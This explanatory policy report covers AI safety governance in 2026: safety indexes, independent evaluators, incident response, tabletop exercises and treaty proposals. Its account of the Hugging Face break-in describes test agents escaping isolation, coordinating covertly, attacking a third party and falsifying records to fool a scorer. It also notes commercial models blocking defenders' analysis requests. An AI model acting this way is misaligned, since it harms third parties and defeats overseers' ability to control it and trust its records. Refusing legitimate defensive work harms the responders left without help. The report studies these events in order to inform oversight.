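The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had seven AI and governance experts grade nine companies in six areas for its 2026 AI Safety Index. The experts used public documents and answers to a questionnaire. Each expert chose how to weigh the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

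The companies did worst on existential safety. None got better than a C−, and most got a D or lower. The experts thought that companies relied too much on reading a model's written reasoning or examining its internal workings to detect bad behaviour, and one objected that "detection is not prevention". They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no full safety framework. The Chinese companies mostly left the matter to their government, which the experts criticised as passivity. Chinese regulators have no binding rules on loss of control, so the companies and the government may each be leaving the problem to the other.

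The grades measure policies and conduct, not how likely a company's models are to cause a disaster. Several of the graders, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have warned publicly about existential risk, so a panel of sceptics would probably have given higher grades in that area. The index uses evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so it doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face or OpenAI's pause. But anyone can check one of its findings without expert judgement, by comparing the old and new versions of a pause commitment.

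METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has examined Anthropic's reasoning in more depth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that a severe, general and undetected flaw in their goals is very unlikely. If such a flaw did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. By the company's own account, these safeguards are weak, so its case depends mostly on the first two claims.

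Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion is only mildly reassuring, because an argument based on models' limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable.

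METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A second METR review had much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks these models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had revised that threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report. Revising a threshold can be sensible when researchers learn more, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the model or only the standard has changed.

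### How independent are the evaluators?

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Under the terms it announced that month in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

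The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. The blogger SE Gyges objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

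But METR has been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. After METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report from February, it expected the company to change the public text. Restrictions on evidence are a more serious problem than friendships. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, since speeding up rivals would also be bad for safety, but the public still has to take METR's word for the result. A government evaluator with security clearance could see the evidence, pass it to officials who can act on it and keep it from competitors.

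More access will not settle everything, because the science is young and, as Cotra points out, there are no agreed ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on safety tests because it learned in training to pass them, so an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without learning whether they work.

### When an alarm goes off

Most of what companies publish is about preventing a disaster. OpenAI's new monitoring rules are an exception, because they specify what staff do in the first hour of a possible loss of control.

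The system's detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably broken through an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

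Staff rightly do not have to show that the model is dangerous before they stop it. The alert also goes out far sooner than California's 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents. A government could require companies to send the same alert to a duty officer, which would cost almost nothing.

The rules are only a company's own procedure, and they work only if the company detects the problem. OpenAI did not begin monitoring all of Astra's work with tools until August 7. Before the summer's incidents, it did not monitor all training and testing in which models could use tools. A 30-minute deadline also does not help once a copy of the model is on somebody else's computers.

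### What companies and their staff ask of governments

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter asks for the means to halt development, including ways to check that everyone has slowed down, but not for an immediate halt.

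Amodei makes more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlines a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

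At OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, a new generation of models would take about four weeks, compared with about 20 weeks in 2024. If the wait were added to those four weeks, each generation would take roughly 13 to 17 weeks, which is still faster than in 2024 but three to four times as long as without the rule. Officials would have about three months to test each model instead of one. That is a substantial gain for a rule that lets companies keep building, but it helps only if the tests can detect the danger.

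Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry bending regulation to its own benefit. Anthropic has a motive, since it is preparing to sell shares to the public and would gain from rules that its smaller competitors struggle to meet. A leaked draft bill from the company adds support to the charge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who generally favours strict safety rules, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the draft would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

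Other parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as self-interest. A power to block training and a compulsory wait would constrain the most advanced companies, including Anthropic, more than anyone else. Self-interest and public interest can also coincide, and blocking risky training would reduce the danger no matter who proposed it. Legislators should therefore judge each provision by what it does.

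Critics on the other side think Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings. A November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company", because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories include Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. That ranking is consistent with the statement, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still be unsafe, and the top grade in the index was a C+.

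Anthropic usually defends itself by arguing that it can do more good at the frontier than outside it. That is plausible if its example and research make other developers safer, but doubtful if its models mainly push them to go faster. Governments do not have to resolve this before acting. Even if Anthropic is sincere, it needs a law to bind its rivals, and the public needs one to bind Anthropic in case it is not.

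### What no company can do

A company that publishes a strict framework cannot force its rivals to adopt it. Others may copy it, as many did after Anthropic's first policy, but they may also follow if the company later weakens it. Companies could agree among themselves to slow down, although competition law limits such agreements and nobody could force a company to join.

An AI company cannot command emergency services. If it discovered that somebody had used its model to make a pathogen, it could close the account, hand over its records and warn the authorities, but it could not test travellers, distribute vaccines or close schools. OpenAI's response to a model with Critical biological capability includes helping to improve public policy and pandemic preparedness, which amounts to conceding that its safeguards might fail and that others would have to deal with the result. If a model escaped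 to rented computers, the company would have to ask the computers' owner to disconnect them.

A company also cannot negotiate with states. Anthropic can tell American legislators that it would accept a 90-day wait, but it cannot offer the Chinese government the same terms on behalf of OpenAI and Google, or inspect a Chinese laboratory to check that it is also waiting. Employees who sign *Pacing the Frontier* are asking for an agreement that only governments can make.

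## How have governments fared in exercises and real incidents?

AI companies would depend on governments in a serious emergency, but officials have had little practice at handling one. Researchers have run a few table-top exercises, in which people talk through their decisions in an invented crisis, and the players lost time because they did not know what they were facing. When a real attack happened in July 2026, it was probably over before any official heard of it.

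### Three European exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. The exercises followed RAND's "Day After" method, in which participants discuss how to respond to a crisis, then discuss it again after the organisers make it worse.

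The fictional crisis began when criminals used FlowGPT, a frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety restrictions. Anyone could download that model, so the officials had no leverage over it, though they had some over the company they funded.

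Participants first debated whether they were facing a crisis instead of responding to it, because nobody had agreed beforehand when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national emergency. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Restricting the model would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company the state had paid to build up. A French government might be just as reluctant to restrict Mistral.

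The officials proposed several ways to protect critical systems, including limiting access to the model and simulating attacks to find weaknesses. But no agency had assessed how exposed those systems were, so they could not tell which to protect first. They also debated whether to share intelligence with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. On public communication, they found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

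Participants wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance, build their own capacity to test models, and arrange for developers to share information. Shamir and colleagues note that public funding and procurement would give governments leverage to get that information. A ministry that funds or buys a model could write a duty to report incidents into the contract without waiting for a new law, but the contract would not bind the developer of the open-weight competitor.

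### An attack with no known attacker

People were misusing FlowGPT, but nobody had lost control of it. RAND's American exercise, which Smith and colleagues ran four times from spring 2025, was about loss of control. For two hours, players acted as the president's most senior security advisers. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks had occurred worldwide. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

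The players' choices in the first round depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed an escaped AI system, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, and a wrong guess could start a confrontation between nuclear powers while the AI agents kept spreading.

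Some measures made sense regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. Players in every run also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most at risk, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible or how it would affect the economy. They had no list of systems to shut down, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too broad to identify specific systems.

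By the second round, the players' ideas for fighting back ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the responders needed. Players in one run realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone and internet networks they were counting on to coordinate their response.

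### What an exercise can show

Exercises like these are good at revealing missing plans. If several groups ask for a way to shut down infected machines and nobody in the room knows of one, there probably isn't one, or at least the people who would need it haven't heard of it.

The games are much weaker evidence of how a government would behave. Smith and colleagues count only 17 current or former officials among the 50 players, 11 of them in a single run. Most of the others were analysts whom RAND chose for their knowledge of AI, so the findings partly reflect what such people already believed. Decisions in a game also have no real consequences, since no company's lawyers object and no markets fall. In the second round, the organisers told the players exactly what had caused the attack, which real officials might not learn for months. The players' alarm is not evidence of how likely the scenario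 is, because the organisers chose it.

A more informative design would give some groups a capability that others lack and compare the results. Smith and colleagues suggest something similar for future runs, in which players might be able to trace an attack quickly. Such comparisons could help a government decide which capabilities to fund.

The four American and three European sessions involved roughly 100 players in total. More than 5,000 people took part in a two-day EU exercise in June 2026 on cyberattacks against railways and shipping, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. It tested the EU's crisis response blueprint and its reserve of cybersecurity help. Europe can evidently run large exercises when it has a plan to test. A discussion among 20 people playing ministers cannot test whether night-shift staff at a data centre would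 know what to do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

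The timeline below combines OpenAI's August 26 technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a Reuters report by Rozen.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI staff to similar activity, and they decide not to stop the test |
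| July 5 | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal system and takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an unknown AI system and reported it to law enforcement |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate, connect its agents to the break-in and inform Hugging Face |
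| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 23 | A White House official says that the president's technology adviser knows about the incident and is monitoring it |

The victim therefore detected the attack before the company whose agents carried it out. OpenAI made the connection about eight weeks after the first sighting by its staff, and it accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In early July, the people in charge of incident response had not understood what the agents' message board meant.

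Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised on July 16, when Hugging Face announced the attack, that one of its agents was responsible, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI says it realised on July 20. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI knew for several days before it told Hugging Face, which had already gone to law enforcement by then.

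Attribution had troubled RAND's players. In this case, the two companies managed it about a week after the break-in ended, by sharing what they had found. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised them as ones it had already replaced. If OpenAI had kept quiet, or if the agents had belonged to an uncooperative company abroad, investigators might have kept looking for human hackers.

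### What officials did

The White House adviser was Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president and does not run emergencies. There is no obvious public sign that any federal agency took charge, though officials may have done more in private. OpenAI (2026) did not mention informing any government body in its July 21 statement. A week later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

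No official is known to have ordered a halt. OpenAI ended the test on July 20 and, on July 25, stopped all use of the research model most responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that earlier in the year the White House restricted access to Anthropic's models and told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful ones, but later withdrew both restrictions. A pause on releases would not have affected the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 to give the government clearer powers.

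California's reporting law did not help either. On August 10 an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Under the law's definition of a reportable incident, which is identical in New York and Illinois, the break-in could count only as a model deceiving its developer, because it had injured nobody. The deception would also have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, since nobody had been hurt.

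When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was not public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR reported on August 26 that they had. The agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. They were mainly trying to fool the automated scoring system, which may or may not count as deceiving the developer. The emergency office had given its answer 16 days before METR's report. A law that requires reporting only once an incident's meaning is clear will often miss the incidents officials most need to hear about.

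Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected abilities or security failures, including in unreleased models. Officials would receive more trivial reports, but short initial notices, with details on request, would keep the burden manageable. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his stricter bill, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but OpenAI, which opposed it, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

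### Investigations and a lawsuit

State attorneys general made the most visible use of legal powers. Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On August 24, nearly five weeks after OpenAI's admission, the Alabama Attorney General went further and announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

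On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and of creating a "public nuisance" by endangering infrastructure, institutions and people. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

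OpenAI's own account of May and June partly supports that charge, though seeing agents break rules inside the company differs somewhat from foreseeing an attack on somebody else. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. The first point may not help it much, because a well-known problem is easier to foresee. If Bonta wins, a court could impose rules on how OpenAI tests unreleased models. But a lawsuit that begins four months after the event cannot replace emergency powers. The European Commission's inquiries are also at an early stage.

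Private researchers conducted the most detailed outside investigation. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine, excluded its own investigation and repairs from the scope, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. The findings about the agents are valuable, but they do not establish whether OpenAI acted properly on its early warnings, which a regulator would probably want to know first.

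A government investigator would need considerable resources to do better. METR had more than 1,000 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It estimates that the work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. A public agency should not have to depend on the company it is investigating for such resources.

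### When a government runs the tests

Many proposals for controlling AI would give government testers a larger role, which makes sense because a public institute has no product to sell. But government testers could have the same kind of accident as OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute also measures how well models can carry out long hacking operations, and OpenAI cited the institute's results when it disclosed the break-in. Evaluators often switch off safeguards for such tests, because tests with safeguards on would underestimate what a model can do.

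If a model escaped from a government test and attacked a software company, the testers would have to investigate their own mistake, and their minister might prefer to keep it quiet. A state that tests dangerous models therefore needs containment at least as strict as it would demand from a company, and its testers should have to report accidents to someone outside their organisation.

### How good a guide is July to a worse emergency?

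The Hugging Face break-in was far from an existential catastrophe, and in several ways it was easy to handle. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them without anyone else's permission. They were aiming for a better test score and showed little sign of aiming to survive or spread. The victim was an AI company with its own AI-based detection system, and it cooperated with OpenAI from the start.

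OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family of models on July 29, nine days after the company began containing the incident. If a developer can take that long to find every version on its own machines, officials searching for copies on rented computers around the world would probably take much longer.

When Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the requests were blocked because the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. A hospital or ministry with no such alternative ready could have lost valuable time. Governments can avoid this cheaply by choosing and checking a model before they need it, or by arranging for developers to give emergency responders special access.

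The limited official response is weaker evidence of how governments would handle something worse. By the time officials knew what had happened, the attack was over and nobody had been hurt, so it was arguably proportionate to leave the matter to the companies and the courts. A government facing hundreds of deaths would presumably do far more, and improvise where it lacked a suitable law. The episode is also little evidence of how well leaders would make hard decisions quickly, because none of them had to in July.

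The incident is better evidence of whether governments would find out in time. A much more dangerous system might also first appear as odd activity that a company's staff mistake for an ordinary fault in a test, and it might conceal its activity better. RAND's exercises skip this stage because the players know from the start that there is a crisis. A government could instead start an exercise with an ambiguous alert at an AI company and measure how many hours pass before anyone calls an official.

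## Can a country prepare on its own?

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so in July 2026 a single government could in principle have questioned or instructed everyone involved. Most governments would not have that power. A model trained in California or Beijing could copy itself to computers on another continent, and a pathogen made with its help would cross borders like any other. A country can prepare for the consequences on its own, but can prevent the catastrophe only if the dangerous model is within its reach.

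A country that slows AI development on its own achieves little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not make others stop, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and six months would still help officials who needed time to test a model or pass a law.

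### Why each side keeps going

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 15 points and the other loses 15. In a catastrophe, each loses 100. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 12% if only one does and 2% if neither does. The numbers are invented. The table shows the average result, with A's score first.

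| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | −2, −2 | −27, +3 |
| **A races** | +3, −27 | −20, −20 |

A scores better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A scores +3 by racing and −2 by holding back. If B races, A scores −20 by racing and −27 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both race and score −20, although each would have scored −2 if both had held back.

If each country can check what the other is doing, it can promise to hold back for as long as the other does. Suppose A cheats, and B has a probability *p* of noticing and starting to race as well. A then scores 3 − 23*p* on average, which is worse than −2 once *p* is above about 22%. Inspections can therefore deter cheating without catching every violation. The detection rate needed rises with the value of the lead, and would have to be above about 63% if the lead were worth 40 points.

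Verification cannot help if leaders think the race is safe. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% whatever anyone does, two countries that race score the same as two that hold back, so an agreement gains them nothing. If they believed there was a 40% chance of catastrophe even if only one country raced, a country racing alone would score −25. Each would then be willing to hold back if it was sure the other would too. Persuading leaders that the risk is real may matter as much as inspecting data centres.

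Computing power is probably the easiest thing to inspect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies it as one of the most promising targets because frontier models need so much. Governments could control where the chips go or build monitoring into them. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack also describes workable ways to check some agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

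### From Bletchley to the Carolina Principles

Governments have met often to discuss AI since November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

| Meeting | Who took part or signed | Language on severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
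| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Stronger: described AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | Weaker: a general call for safe and trustworthy AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Still weak: mostly about sharing AI's benefits |
| UN dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 | Open to all 193 member states | Stronger, but in a scientific report, not a government promise |
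| G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, September 2026 | All G20 members | Weaker: put proven harms ahead of hypothetical ones |

The Seoul summit produced the strongest commitments. Ministers listed deception and unauthorised self-copying among the AI abilities that could pose severe risks, and planned to work out shared danger thresholds in time for the Paris summit. Sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The Paris statement contained no shared thresholds. The American vice president, JD Vance, argued there for opportunity over safety, while the British government complained that the text did too little about national security. The United States signed on again in New Delhi, but the document contained only voluntary initiatives.

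In Geneva, a 40-member scientific panel presented the first annual report of its kind to the UN. The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control agents lag behind. The panel's chairs recommended no policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This protects the panel's credibility, but it meant no government had to accept or reject a proposal.

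The consultations before Geneva help explain why the language has softened as more countries have joined. Tanner and colleagues report that, among more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A country with few computers and engineers has good reason to ask for those before a treaty on superintelligence. The dialogue may not last long, since the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

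In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), G20 ministers urge every level of government to write policies that promote innovation. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the principles also advise countries to avoid creating new AI regulators and to consider the cost of delaying a product. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), the principles favour rules about demonstrated harms over those about hypothetical risks. That standard excludes existential risk. G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles in Florida in December.

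The principles may not change much, since the EU endorsed them and still enforces its AI Act. G20 institutions also don't all take the same view. A few days before the ministers met, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers that many countries have no protocols for developing and releasing frontier models. Faegre Drinker reports that he asked for globally coordinated steps.

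The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are gathering separate groups of partners, neither of which is organised around severe risk. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a pro-growth statement on AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hopes to host in Shanghai.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

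The United States and China also agreed, at a summit between Trump and Xi in May 2026, to start government talks on AI, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). When the two leaders met again in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, the summit produced no major breakthrough, but experts still thought the steps important.

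A channel like this could have helped the players in RAND's American exercise, who had to decide whether China or an escaped AI system had attacked Los Angeles. In a real crisis, the president's advisers could call Beijing and ask. Deciding whether to believe the answer would be easier if both sides had already used the channel for small incidents. A low threshold would give them that practice, but it would also mean admitting embarrassing failures to a rival, so both governments have a reason to set it high.

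The US and China had begun their AI dialogue by November 11, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen eight days later, Xi called for coordination on AI safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

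Trump and Xi did agree that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but Bessent described the agreement in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" would start without a human. The second version is narrower and would leave many smaller decisions to machines.

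Keeping people in charge of weapons closes off one way an uncontrolled AI system could do enormous damage. But the agreement does not cover the training of frontier models, and it concerns devices of the kind Harack expects to be hardest to inspect. Neither side has agreed to let the other inspect its large data centres, which would be easier to check. That same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is country A's reasoning in the table. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December.

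### Agreements drafted before a crisis

In March 2026, Chatham House, a London think tank, proposed that governments unwilling to sign a strong treaty now could prepare the text for when they are willing. Diplomats would agree on the treaty's scope, main obligations and wording, then leave the draft unsigned. They would write it in modules so that leaders could pick the parts that fitted the crisis, such as an AI-made biological weapon or a runaway military system. Crossing agreed "red lines" would automatically trigger certain steps, such as a duty to report the threat.

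There is a good precedent for drafting an international agreement before countries are ready to adopt it. An American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, existed years before countries adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. However, negotiators had many years to work on it, and countries did not adopt it in an emergency.

For evidence on emergencies, Chatham House compared three earlier crises:

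- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** hit every major economy at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum, turned an existing body into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.
- **WannaCry**, a 2017 cyberattack, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it by registering a web address. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no institution had the job.
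- **COVID-19** was by far the deadliest, but it produced little lasting international machinery. Governments disputed where the virus came from and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization could not compel anyone.

Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce good rules if it harms all the major powers equally, has a clear cause, and occurs in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. Three cases are too few to establish this, and Chernobyl, which Chatham House also cites, fits it badly because the 1986 disaster harmed the Soviet Union far more than the United States, yet still led to binding conventions on nuclear safety. The advice to build institutions before a crisis has better support, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could host the negotiations on those conventions.

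A loss of control over AI might resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis. Other countries would blame the country whose laboratory developed the system, and the cause might be unclear for weeks. Chatham House recommends that countries agree in advance on how to investigate an incident jointly, which would help with both problems. It also suggests that the network of government AI safety institutes could supply cross-border response teams, starting with allies who already share intelligence.

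Enforcement would rely on existing national authorities and international bodies, and Chatham House would leave the hardest questions about enforcement until countries approve the agreement. That makes the agreement much easier to draft, but leaders would have to settle who can punish whom in the middle of the crisis. The larger problem is that the method relies on a disaster happening first, so it fails if humanity can't recover from the first serious loss of control.

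### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to stop before any such disaster. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans developing superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. People could keep using today's AI and building specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

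The treaty would limit AI training by the number of calculations it takes:

1. Above 10²⁴ calculations, training is forbidden. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, already needed about four times as many.
2. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the work.
3. Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.

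To check this, members would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips.

The treaty would also ban some AI research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They include the ban because better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer would need only 10²² calculations to do what takes 10²⁴ today, and could run them without permission. Perhaps tens of thousands of people at most have the skills for such research, so the coalition could interview them and protect those who report violations. It would be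 hard to do this without intimidating other scientists.

Members would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with any other means they had of disrupting the project. This could work against a small country, but if the violator were China or the United States, the other would be threatening a nuclear-armed state. Scher and colleagues concede that a member might eventually have to choose between tolerating a rival's secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence itself.

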